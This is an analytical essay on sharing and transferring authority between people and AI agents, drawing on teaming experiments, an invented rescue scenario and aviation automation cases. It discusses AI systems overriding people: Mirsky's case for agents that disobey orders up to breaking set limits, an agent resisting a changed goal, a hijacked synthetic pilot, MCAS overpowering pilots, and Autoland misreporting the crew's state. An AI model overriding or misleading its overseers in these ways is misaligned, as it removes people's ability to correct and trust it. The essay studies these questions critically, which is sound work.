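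Kroon's participants had to decide for themselves when RescueBot deserved its authority back. In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose a running score instead. Team members would rate each other on capability (whether a teammate can do the job now), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it respects the team's goals and its legal and ethical limits). The scores would rise and fall during a mission. If the best-qualified member for a job had a low score, the job could go to the next best, provided that member would also stay within those limits.

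To illustrate the idea, Baber and colleagues simulated four agents finding their way through a maze. Some squares held tokens for one agent to collect but trapped others, so an agent could help the team, rescue a teammate or pursue its own goal. The researchers rated how well each type of agent could do each job, from 0 (unable to do it) to 3 (needs no help). They report that the combined trust score rose and fell as they had assumed it would. No people took part, and the researchers do not show that a team does better if it assigns work by these scores.

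A visible score might still help with a problem from the fire-alarm experiment, in which people followed a robot that had just guided them badly. If the agent sent Jonas up a wrong track in the afternoon, its lower score would remind him and Mara of the mistake in the evening. But a bad route is weak evidence of whether the agent can read a river gauge. With a single overall score, Mara might take away the agent's power to recall people because of its poor map-reading, and Jonas would lose his only warning of the flood. A separate score for each job would avoid this, but would need more evidence than one evening's search is likely to provide.

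Baber and colleagues also suggest that the whole team, both people and agents, should share accountability for a failed mission. But agents have nothing to lose, so the people would bear all the accountability.

The third project, STAR-SKY, is a flight simulator for studying how to divide work between a military pilot and an AI. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on missions to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on to handle altitude and heading, or with an AI that recommended when it should take over. They could accept or reject the AI's recommendations.

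| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommends taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The participants performed best and reported the lowest workload with the AI. But Paul and colleagues do not say how many people took part or test whether the differences could be due to chance. If people flew the missions in the order the paper lists, they used the AI on the last of each set of three flights, after practising the same mission twice.

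Adding an ordinary autopilot raised performance by 17 percentage points, and the AI raised it by another 8. Unlike the autopilot, the AI could fly the aircraft to its next objective. The additional gain may therefore come from the AI's greater abilities and have little to do with who suggested the change of control.

The AI in this study only gave advice. Paul and colleagues write that the system may eventually take control without the pilot's agreement when there is too little time for a person to decide. Inagaki and Sheridan's argument for letting a machine act is strongest in those moments, but this study did not test them.

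## What happens when the goal changes

In the experiments on assigning work, the team's goal stayed the same, but a real search team may have to switch goals within minutes. One argument for letting a machine share authority is that a team should respond faster to such a change if its members accept that authority may pass between person and agent.

Richards asserts a version of this without testing it, writing that a system becomes "more flexible and responsive to changes" if control of a task can switch between people and agents. This claim is only about control. Richards addresses acceptance elsewhere, writing that people may see an agent either as a machine under their orders or as an equal member of the team, and that only the second view lets the team develop as a human team would.

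Suppose the missing walker phones Mara from a quarry on the south side of the hill and says he has a broken ankle. The team must now stop searching and take him a stretcher. Mara tells the agent, which sends Jonas a new route. If Jonas accepts that the agent may redirect him, he turns round at once. Otherwise he calls Mara to check, and she may be on the phone to the ambulance.

But suppose Mara's message never reaches the agent, which keeps sending Jonas along the north bank. If he has heard about the quarry and questions the agent's directions, he will soon ask why he is still searching, but if he is used to deferring, he may assume the agent has a reason. The Lego builders described earlier made more mistakes about what their team was doing when the robot had assigned all the work, so Jonas may also know too little to notice that anything is wrong.

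The two arguments concern different parts of the delay:

time to respond = time to notice the change + time to settle who decides + time to tell everyone and replan

Accepting an agent's authority shortens the argument after a change is noticed, but deferring to the agent may delay noticing it. If acceptance saves 30 seconds of argument but nobody notices for five minutes that the agent is pursuing an old goal, the team is slower overall. The claim that acceptance helps a team adapt faster is therefore most plausible when the agent learns of the change first, and least plausible when the agent misses it. It also matters whether people accept that authority can pass back to them. The trauma surgeons took back the lead as easily as they gave it up, which is different from getting used to following.

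### Three types of goal

A new order from Mara may leave older goals in place. In 2010, Baxter and Richards sorted goals into three types by who sets them and how much the person is involved. Richards repeats their scheme, and the table applies it to the walker's call.

| Type of goal | Who sets it | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-specified | A person, as a top-level order | Find the walker | Take a stretcher to the quarry |
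| User-delegated | A person, who stays involved while the agent pursues it | Search the far bank, with Mara approving each crossing | Cancel it, along with any request for approval |
| Internal | The agent, as a step toward the top-level goal | Have Jonas at the ford by five o'clock | Drop it unless it helps with the stretcher |

The user-specified goal is the easiest to change, because Mara gives a new order and the agent replaces the old one.

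The delegated goal is harder because Mara is responsible for part of the work. If the agent asked her to approve a crossing just before the walker phoned, the request is still on her screen. She might approve it while talking to the ambulance crew, and Jonas would cross a rising river to look for a man who is no longer missing. The agent should therefore withdraw its old requests as soon as it receives the new order.

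Internal goals are the most likely to stay active by accident after an order is cancelled. Richards notes that people may not know about them, and Mara can't cancel a goal she doesn't know about. If the agent still has the goal of getting Jonas to the ford by five, it may send him to the quarry by a slow route that passes the ford, and neither he nor Mara would know why. One remedy is for the agent to record which order each internal goal serves, so that cancelling the order also cancels everything that depends on it.

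### The duty to tell teammates

Joint-intention theory, which Levesque, Cohen and Nunes set out in *On Acting Together* (1990), explains what teammates owe each other when a goal ends. In this theory, a team has a joint goal when its members all want it, all believe it has not yet been achieved, and all know this about each other. They stay committed until they all believe the goal has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters.

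A member who privately discovers one of these things can stop pursuing the goal but must make sure the others know. When the walker phones, Mara no longer has a reason to search, but she must tell Jonas and the agent. The agent has the same duty if it learns the walker's position first. It would fail if it only gave Jonas a new route and left Mara to work out why he had changed direction.

Sending a message isn't enough either, because the theory requires everyone to know that everyone else knows. Until Jonas confirms he has read the message, Mara has to assume he may still be searching.

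The duty covers only goals that the team shares, so the agent doesn't have to announce every internal goal it drops. If it did, Jonas would stop reading the messages. But if Jonas is riding to the ford because of one of these internal goals, he needs to know when the agent abandons it. A sensible rule would be for the agent to report a change whenever a person is acting on the old goal.

### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

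A synthetic teammate is an agent that fills a role a human would otherwise fill. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) studied one in a simulated drone crew with participants from Arizona State University. The navigator planned the route, the pilot flew the drone and the photographer took pictures of targets on the ground. They communicated by text, and each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

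In some of the 30 teams, the pilot was a computer model of human thinking. In others, the pilot was a novice, like the other participants, or an experimenter who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right time.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
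| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The teams with a synthetic pilot scored about as well as those with a novice, and the difference in team scores could easily be chance. But they took longer to photograph each target, volunteered less information, and had to repeat more of their requests.

Cooke and colleagues describe these teams as requesting information more than they offered it, and note that they did not question each other less often with practice. However, they started with only about five or six questions per mission, compared with 14 in the novices' teams, so they had fewer to cut. The researchers had also given people templates for writing to the synthetic pilot, which may have discouraged other messages.

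Missions occasionally included a surprise, such as a new target partway through, which was the nearest thing to a changed goal. The odds of handling a surprise successfully were about four times as high for the experts' teams as for the novices' teams, and about seven times as high as for the teams with a synthetic pilot. The teams with a synthetic pilot did not do clearly worse than the novices' teams.

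The pilot had the same role in all three kinds of team, so differences in formal authority can't explain these results. The expert's habit of asking for and sharing information at the right time is a more likely explanation, although the expert also flew better. This fits joint-intention theory, because a new target is useful only once the right teammates know about it. But the overall goal of photographing targets never changed, and the experiment didn't measure whether people accepted the pilot's authority.

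In an earlier experiment in the same project, twenty teams all had a human pilot, but the researchers told half of them that the pilot was synthetic. People in the teams told this thought more highly of the pilot and were keener to work with the same one again. They also made 696 suggestions to each other, compared with 511 in the other teams. Cooke and colleagues interpret this difference as a wish to control the automation.

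That interpretation is uncertain, because the overall difference in suggestions could be chance. Ninety percent of the navigators and photographers who had supposedly worked with a synthetic pilot also said afterwards that they had suspected a human, though being asked may have given them the idea. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people who like an agent accept its authority. Jonas, for example, may enjoy working with the agent and still want to tell it what to do.

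### When the pilot fails or changes sides

In *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, Lematta (2019) used a later version of the drone task with 22 teams. A trained researcher secretly played the synthetic pilot and kept to its limited abilities. Over ten missions, teams faced three kinds of display failure and three kinds of pilot failure. In one pilot failure, the pilot moved on before the photographer had taken the picture, and a teammate had to order it back.

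In the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to enemy territory. The team could stop it by contacting an intelligence officer, played by another researcher. This resembles an agent pursuing the wrong goal, except that an attacker had changed the pilot's goal while the team's stayed the same. A crew that accepted the pilot's authority over the flight would have followed it into enemy territory.

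Lematta counted messages that were new for the team in content, sender or recipient, leaving out routine messages about targets. There were about 45 of these in the mission with the attack, compared with 26 to 32 in the five missions before it. People evidently tried new ways of communicating when the usual ones stopped working.

But teams that sent more new messages didn't reliably perform better. The best teams averaged 46 per mission, the middle group 22 and the worst 36. Lematta suggests that the weakest teams may have sent new messages at the wrong time or about the wrong things. These comparisons cover only 19 teams, and Lematta used a looser standard than usual for ruling out chance.

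Lematta also cites a finding by McNeese and colleagues that members of the best teams in this task trusted their teammates more than members of other teams did. This comes closer than the earlier experiments to linking acceptance with adaptation, because the researchers had ranked the teams partly by how many faults they overcame. But overcoming faults gives teammates more reason to trust each other, so success may have produced the trust. Trusting a teammate is also different from accepting its right to direct you.

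Lematta reports the average number of faults each group overcame, but not how many teams caught the hijacked pilot. The number of teams that caught it would be the most useful figure for judging whether trusting teams notice when an agent has the wrong goal.

### Whether people still check

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly how the division of decisions affects people's attention. Each of the 41 participants supervised four simulated drones that searched several roads for soldiers. The goal was to find a road without enemies that a supply convoy could use.

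Each person flew one five-minute mission in each of four modes. In manual mode, the drones photographed possible targets and the person classified them as friendly, enemy or neutral. In advice mode, the drones also suggested a classification. In consent mode, they selected one and the person confirmed or changed it. In veto mode, they recorded a classification as settled, and the person could reopen it.

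| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose the wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

People identified more targets correctly in the consent and veto modes, with less effort and stress. But they left more of the drones' wrong classifications uncorrected in veto mode than in consent or advice mode. They also found fewer of the targets the drones had missed.

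This supports the worry that people who leave decisions to an agent stop noticing its mistakes. The evidence is modest, because the drones misclassified only two targets per mission and overall accuracy was about the same in consent and veto modes. The choice of road is even less informative, since so few people got it wrong. But the participants knew the drones would be wrong roughly one time in ten, and many still didn't check.

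Participants' stated trust didn't differ clearly between the modes. A team may therefore need to watch whether people check the agent's work, because asking about trust may not reveal that they have stopped checking. Rebensky and colleagues also excluded six people with extreme scores for trust or for taking their own photographs, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust. These six were the people most likely to show the effects of very high or very low acceptance.

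The goal didn't change during a mission. If it had, the consent mode might have given people a chance to notice that the drones were still looking for the wrong thing. On the hillside, Mara could keep that chance by having the agent ask her to confirm the goal at intervals, which would interrupt her less than confirming every route.

### Permission to switch tasks

An agent can respond faster if it doesn't have to ask first. Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*, tested this in a computer game set in an office. A person and a simulated robot sorted documents, books and rubbish from delivery boxes. When the doorbell rang, one of them had to answer it in time or the team lost the delivery. The person could see only part of the room and sometimes missed the bell.

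Fifty people each played three eight-minute rounds with one of five agents, so only ten people played with each agent. One agent waited for commands, one asked what to do, one suggested an action and waited for approval, and one switched tasks by itself and informed the person. The fifth varied its initiative. For example, it answered the door without asking if the person was far away, but asked the person to go if they were closer.

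Teams with the adaptive agent had the highest average score, 220, compared with 211 for teams with the agent that switched by itself and between 197 and 206 for the others. These differences could be due to chance. But teams with either of the two agents that could switch without asking accepted clearly more deliveries than the rest.

This is the best evidence here that settling authority in advance saves time. But answering the door changes only the task. Salikutluk and colleagues fixed the overall goal and did not let the agent change it. The gain also came from what the agent was allowed to do, whether or not the person had accepted that arrangement.

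In the experiment, people accepted 66 percent of suggestions from the agent that always waited for approval and 42 percent from the adaptive one. The agent that switched by itself asked for agreement only to get the person to do something differently, and people answered 15 percent of those requests.

Several participants complained that such requests interrupted their own plans. Others missed messages because they were busy, and answering meant moving from the keyboard to the mouse, so people who didn't answer weren't always refusing. Still, participants seemed to prefer that the agent change its own task rather than theirs. This is a problem for the claim about changing goals, because Jonas has to change tasks when the search becomes a rescue.

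The agent also sometimes brought a label of the wrong colour for the document the person was handling. Only three people threw such labels away. The others overruled the agent or changed their own plan to use the label. When they changed their plan, the agent's mistake determined what the team did next. That was harmless in the game because both colours of document earned the same points, but it would matter if Jonas adjusted his search to fit a wrong route.

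An agent can also adapt without authority over the person. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) compared three virtual robots that shared a set of tasks with a person. The first kept to its original plan and only crossed off tasks the person had finished. The second replanned when the person reached a new task, and the third replanned while the person was still on the way. Inferring the person's goal improved both actual and perceived performance. If Jonas turns south after hearing the news, an agent like the third robot could start planning for the quarry before anyone gives it an order.

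### Acceptance and adaptation measured separately

The table shows how closely each experiment comes to testing the claim.

| Study | Measure closest to acceptance | Measure of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues, experiment on beliefs | Wanting to work with the pilot again | None |
| Cooke and colleagues, experiment on pilots | None | Dealing with new targets and other surprises |
| Lematta | Trust in teammates | Overcoming faults and an attack |
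| Rebensky and colleagues | Trust ratings and taking one's own photographs | Correcting the drones' mistakes |
| Salikutluk and colleagues | Accepting the agent's suggestions | Answering the door in time |

None of the studies first measured whether people accepted that authority could pass back and forth and then changed the team's overall goal, though three came close to doing both, so the claim remains untested. Research on passing control is scarce in general. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 experiments and other empirical studies of human-AI teams and found only eight mainly about autonomy and the division of control.

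A proper test would randomly assign some teams to practise passing authority in both directions between people and the agent, then change the goal partway through a mission. The agent would learn of the change first in some missions, and a person would in others. If the practised teams were faster than the others only when the agent knew first, accepting these transfers of authority would be speeding up decisions without helping people notice an outdated goal.

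The agent can also cause problems when it adapts. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe research by Bansal and colleagues in which updating an AI to be more accurate could make its team perform worse, because people had learned to predict the old version. An agent that suddenly plans for a new goal may confuse Jonas in the same way, even if every route it sends is correct.

### When the agent refuses the new order

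The agent may also understand a new order and refuse it. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that AI teammates should sometimes do this, as guide dogs do. A guide dog learns to stay put when its handler tells it to walk into the path of a car. It disobeys to keep the handler safe.

Mirsky uses a five-step model for such decisions, developed earlier with Stone. Suppose Mara orders Jonas to take the stretcher to the quarry by the shortest route, which crosses the ford. The agent would go through the steps as follows:

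1. It starts from its standing goals, which include keeping the searchers safe.
2. It interprets the immediate goal, which is to get the stretcher to the quarry.
3. It infers Mara's plan, which is to save time by using the ford.
4. It checks whether the plan is consistent with both goals and finds that the river is too high.
5. It mediates, by asking a question, proposing another plan or, if necessary, overriding the order. Here it might suggest a bridge upstream.

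This goes further than rejecting a bad command. Mirsky describes a guide robot that could safely make the next turn but sees that the route will lead to a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot proposes a different route while the handler can still reach the destination. The agent at the ford would likewise be more useful if it mentioned the bridge before Jonas set off.

Intelligent disobedience could therefore help a team reach its new goal, but it could also make the agent defend the old one. Suppose the agent never learns about the walker's call and still treats searching the north bank as its mission. When Mara orders Jonas to leave, the agent finds at the fourth step that her order conflicts with the mission. It then resists her just when the team needs it to change direction.

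The agent can make this mistake even when it reasons correctly from what it knows. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots did so when their model left out something people cared about.

The agent therefore has to distinguish an order that pursues the goal badly from one that changes the goal. It may know better than Mara whether the ford is safe, but it has no special knowledge of whether the team should still be searching. If Mara has the authority to set the goal, the agent should treat her order to stop searching as a reason to update its mission. Keeping people safe remains a goal whichever mission she chooses.

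Mirsky's scale of disobedience allows much more than this. At one level, an agent takes control from a person for a limited time when the agent can perform better. At a higher level, it breaks limits people have set, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At the highest level, people no longer give the agent instructions, so disobedience would mean rejecting its mission altogether.

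The argument for the guide dog doesn't extend easily to these cases. A dog that refuses to cross a road usually makes its handler wait briefly, and the danger is easy to recognise. If the warehouse robot is wrong about the fire, it has carried explosives out of the only area where people expected them to be. Mirsky's account is conceptual and doesn't measure how often an agent would judge such cases correctly.

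Two of the robots in these studies resist in milder ways. Some versions of the agent in the office game could question a command once but carried it out if the person insisted. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) describes a robot that interrupts a person or takes control when it expects a hazard or a needlessly long path, but gives way if the person keeps choosing the same action.

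When Mara gives an order to leave the north bank, it makes sense for the agent to object once and then give way. The objection takes a few seconds and gives Mara a chance to discover that the agent hasn't heard about the quarry. This approach works less well for an order to cross the flooded ford, because Mara may insist without having understood the danger. Before sending Jonas that route, the agent should show her the gauge reading and ask her to confirm that she has seen it.

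## The flight deck: captains, crews and automation that takes over

Airline pilots share the flight deck with automation that can block their commands or take over the controls. They also work in crews with firm rules about who decides. The industry developed many of these rules after crashes in which someone on board had known what was wrong.

### How a crew divides authority

Under US rules, the captain, or pilot in command, is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an emergency, the captain may break any rule to the extent that the emergency requires. A captain keeps this authority even when the first officer, the second pilot, has more flying experience.

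In a flight crew, who does which task is separate from who has authority. The pilot flying steers the aircraft or manages the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring talks to air traffic control, runs checklists and watches for mistakes. Captains and first officers commonly take turns flying, so the first officer often has control while the captain has authority. When something goes wrong, the captain can reassign the work, for example by having the first officer fly and handle the radio while the captain deals with the fault.

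This arrangement failed on United Airlines Flight 173. On 28 December 1978, the DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board and the first officer flying. The landing gear came down with a thump, and a light that should have confirmed it had locked stayed dark. The captain kept the aircraft circling for about an hour while the crew investigated the problem and prepared the cabin for a rough landing. The flight engineer, a third crew member who monitored the fuel, warned him that another 15 minutes would leave them very low. They kept circling until the engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed in a suburb about six miles from the airport, killing ten people, including the flight engineer.

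The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for not responding to the low fuel or to his crew's remarks about it. It also criticised the other two crew members for either not grasping how serious the situation was or not getting this across to him. The flight engineer could see the fuel gauges and the first officer was at the controls, but both left the decision to the captain because he had the authority.

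Accidents like this one led the industry to create crew resource management, which trains crews to use what every member knows. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, traces its history. A 1979 simulator study suggested that a crew's performance was related to how the captain led and communicated. Early courses borrowed heavily from business schools and assessed personality and leadership style, and pilots did not like them. Airlines later concentrated on behaviour that an examiner can see, and crews now practise it in flight simulators alongside technical skills.

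A first officer learns to offer information before being asked, and to keep trying until the captain has clearly understood it. Before an important action, the pilot about to take it announces it aloud, the other pilot checks it against the plan, and both watch the result. Crews learn to ask "what is right, not who is right". The captain still makes the decision, but is more likely to know what the crew knows when making it.

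Shively and colleagues say that years of work on teamwork contributed to aviation's safety record. It probably did, but engines, navigation and warning systems also improved over those decades, and the researchers give no figures that separate these effects.

### Limits that a pilot can or can't push through

A first officer can argue with a captain, but an aircraft's designers have usually decided in advance whether a pilot can override the flight computer. Airbus and Boeing have taken different approaches to keeping pilots within the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely.

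Airbus has used hard limits since the A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation, the computers prevent the wing from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. They also limit the bank to 67 degrees and the load to 2.5 times the force of gravity. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel resists once the bank passes about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go further. The two designs correspond to the hard and soft blocks that Inagaki and Sheridan described for a car's steering.

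Hard limits help a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest safe climb at once, without having to feel for the point where the wing would stall.

Supporters of soft limits can point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, which bent the wings, and then landed in San Francisco. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, but hard limits might also have kept the aircraft from rolling over in the first place.

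Hard limits also depend on accurate data. In 2008, one of the three air-data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent out false readings, and the flight computers twice pitched the aircraft down off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. If the computers detect unreliable data, they drop some of the limits. This stops them from acting on bad readings, but it also removes protection while the crew is already dealing with a fault. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the stall protection dropped out, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

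### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like older 737s when its nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

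On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the switches on his control wheel. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

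The pilots had final authority throughout, and could override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. The day before Lion Air Flight 610, a different crew had used these switches when the same aircraft had the same fault, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew of Flight 610 had to work out what was happening while several alarms went off. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

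The accidents violated the rule that nobody should have authority over more than they can handle. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the alarms a failed sensor would set off. The software therefore effectively controlled the aircraft, although nobody had meant to give it authority over the pilots.

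Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back. US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also takes over the controls, but its designers were much more careful about when it may do so. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

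Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why this wasn't enough: false alarms made pilots distrust the warnings, a disoriented pilot might respond wrongly, and an unconscious one could not respond at all. Auto GCAS follows three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
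2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies an open-source version of the system, explains why the system's purpose comes last. Under the first rule, the system switches itself off if it can't verify its sensor readings, because a wrong manoeuvre could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. The original MCAS had no such check. The second rule exists because pilots will turn off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected.

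To find out what pilots count as interference, the engineers had them fly toward terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run, the pilots rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. From these flights the engineers worked out a "nuisance budget":

nuisance budget = time left before the last possible recovery, at the moment when an automatic recovery stops seeming premature

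If this were two seconds, for example, the system would have to start its climb in the last two seconds before a fatal crash became unavoidable, because starting sooner would annoy the pilot.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked that it flew the same recovery they had learned in training, and that two arrows on their display moved together as a takeover approached. Test pilots who have watched a system work many times may trust it more readily than other pilots. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more recklessly, or use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go.

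Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the Air Force tested the system over 103 flights, in which it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Shapiro also describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, kept radioing him to recover, then saw the jet level off by itself.

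Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so they may differ only because one is older.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which have a simpler version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard an alert and recovered the aircraft himself. The cases of unconscious pilots are much more convincing, because those pilots could not have pulled up themselves.

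Pilots can override Auto GCAS or switch it off, but they may seldom feel in conflict with it. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, says in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that most of the pilots it saved did not realise that the system had been flying the aircraft. No pilot wants to hit the ground, so this fits Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture about machines that do what people have failed to do.

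Auto GCAS can also fail along with the instruments the pilot needs. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 in South Korea that had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. It lost both its navigation system and Auto GCAS in less than 30 seconds.

Airliners would be harder to protect in this way. Fighters climb so well that a single manoeuvre is enough, but the open-source version for slower aircraft has to select from climbs straight ahead, to the left and to the right. Aviation Today (2018) reported that Boeing and Airbus had no plans to add such a system in the near future.

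### An automatic landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over for much longer. It is meant for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, and anyone on board can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding to prompts, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). The system then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

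The first emergency use of Garmin's Autoland came on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Garmin confirmed the landing. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) includes the fullest account, a statement from the pilots' company, Buffalo River Aviation. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland took over because of the low pressure, and the pilots "made the decision to leave the system engaged" while they monitored it, ready to take back control. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

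The company said the pilots chose this because of cloud, mountains, ice and the unexplained loss of pressure. The pilots had not given their account when The Air Current, an aviation news service, examined the case. But pilots nearby heard one of the crew on the emergency frequency, so at least one was conscious.

Meanwhile, the system was broadcasting "pilot incapacitation". The King Air's pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the landing, and the tower treated the aircraft as having no working radio. The controller eventually cleared it to land on any runway, adding "if you can hear me". The captain still had authority over the aircraft, but he had left the system in control, and it was giving the tower false information about his crew.

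It is less clear whether the pilots should have done this. The aircraft's official manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but the company relied on the captain's power to break rules in an emergency. On this view, the captain's final authority includes the right to leave a machine in control.

The reason for the restriction is cost. Airliners that land automatically in fog must have two or three of each critical instrument, and the same requirement would make the system too expensive for many small aircraft. Garmin persuaded regulators to relax some of the requirements by arguing that an aircraft without a working pilot will probably crash anyway.

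That argument doesn't cover a conscious crew. Suppose, with invented figures, that Autoland crashes once in 1,000 landings. That would be much safer for passengers whose pilot has collapsed. But if the two pilots would crash only once in 10,000 landings in the same conditions, leaving the system engaged would make a crash ten times as likely. In ice and mountains, with an unexplained fault, the pilots' own risk of crashing may have been high enough to justify leaving it engaged. Nobody can check, because Garmin would not say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

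The pilots may also have lacked information they needed to supervise the landing. For example, Autoland can't break off an approach and try again, and the manual doesn't mention this. According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had this information.

The company also gave the system's "all-or-nothing" design as a reason for leaving it on. The pilots could not take back the radio while the automation kept flying the plane. Garmin had focused on passengers with no pilot to help them, and designed the screens partly to keep frightened people away from the controls. Garmin has since said it is learning from the event.

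As of October 2026, Garmin Autoland still had only one recorded emergency use, according to Daleo (2026) in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. That one success shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but it is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

### What makes a takeover acceptable

The designs differ in who wins a conflict and in when the machine stops.

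| Design | Who wins a conflict | When the machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hard envelope limit | The computer, while it trusts its sensors | When the pilot stops pushing against the limit |
| Soft envelope limit | A pilot who pushes hard enough | When the pilot pushes through or gives way |
| Original MCAS | The pilots, if they cut the power in time | It could start again five seconds after a correction |
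| Auto GCAS | The pilot, who can override it | When the aircraft is climbing safely |
| Emergency Autoland | The pilot, who can cancel it | When the aircraft has stopped on the runway |

Auto GCAS has the strongest case for taking over. It deals with a single hazard, hitting the ground, which every pilot wants to avoid. It acts when the pilot has almost no time left to react, pilots helped set its trigger, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe. The original MCAS also dealt with a narrow hazard, but its trigger relied on one sensor and it activated repeatedly.

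Autoland meets these conditions when the pilot has collapsed. The flight may last another 20 minutes, but nobody on board can use that time to decide what to do. The case for the machine's authority is much weaker when two pilots are conscious, because a person then has time to decide. Pilots may still come to accept using Autoland in that situation. Cirrus's whole-aircraft parachute was controversial when it appeared in 1998, and some pilots faced criticism for using it when they might have landed normally. Its use has since become routine, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives.

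Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that automating every task within a function is generally safer than sharing control, because it leaves less room for misunderstandings between people and machines. Engine computers already work this way, managing fuel and power without the pilot's help. But an engine computer does one narrow job all the time, whereas an emergency system takes over a job from a person. If that person is still awake, misunderstandings can arise again, as they did over the King Air's radio.

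These conditions imply that Mara should not let the hillside agent cut Jonas's engine until the team has tested the trigger. Searchers could ride toward streams of different depths and record where they would stop, much as the fighter pilots did with terrain. The agent would also need a rule for when Jonas gets his throttle back. It would not need this rule if it only ordered him to turn back, because he would keep the throttle, just as pilots keep the controls when they receive a resolution advisory to climb or descend.

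### Automation as a crew member

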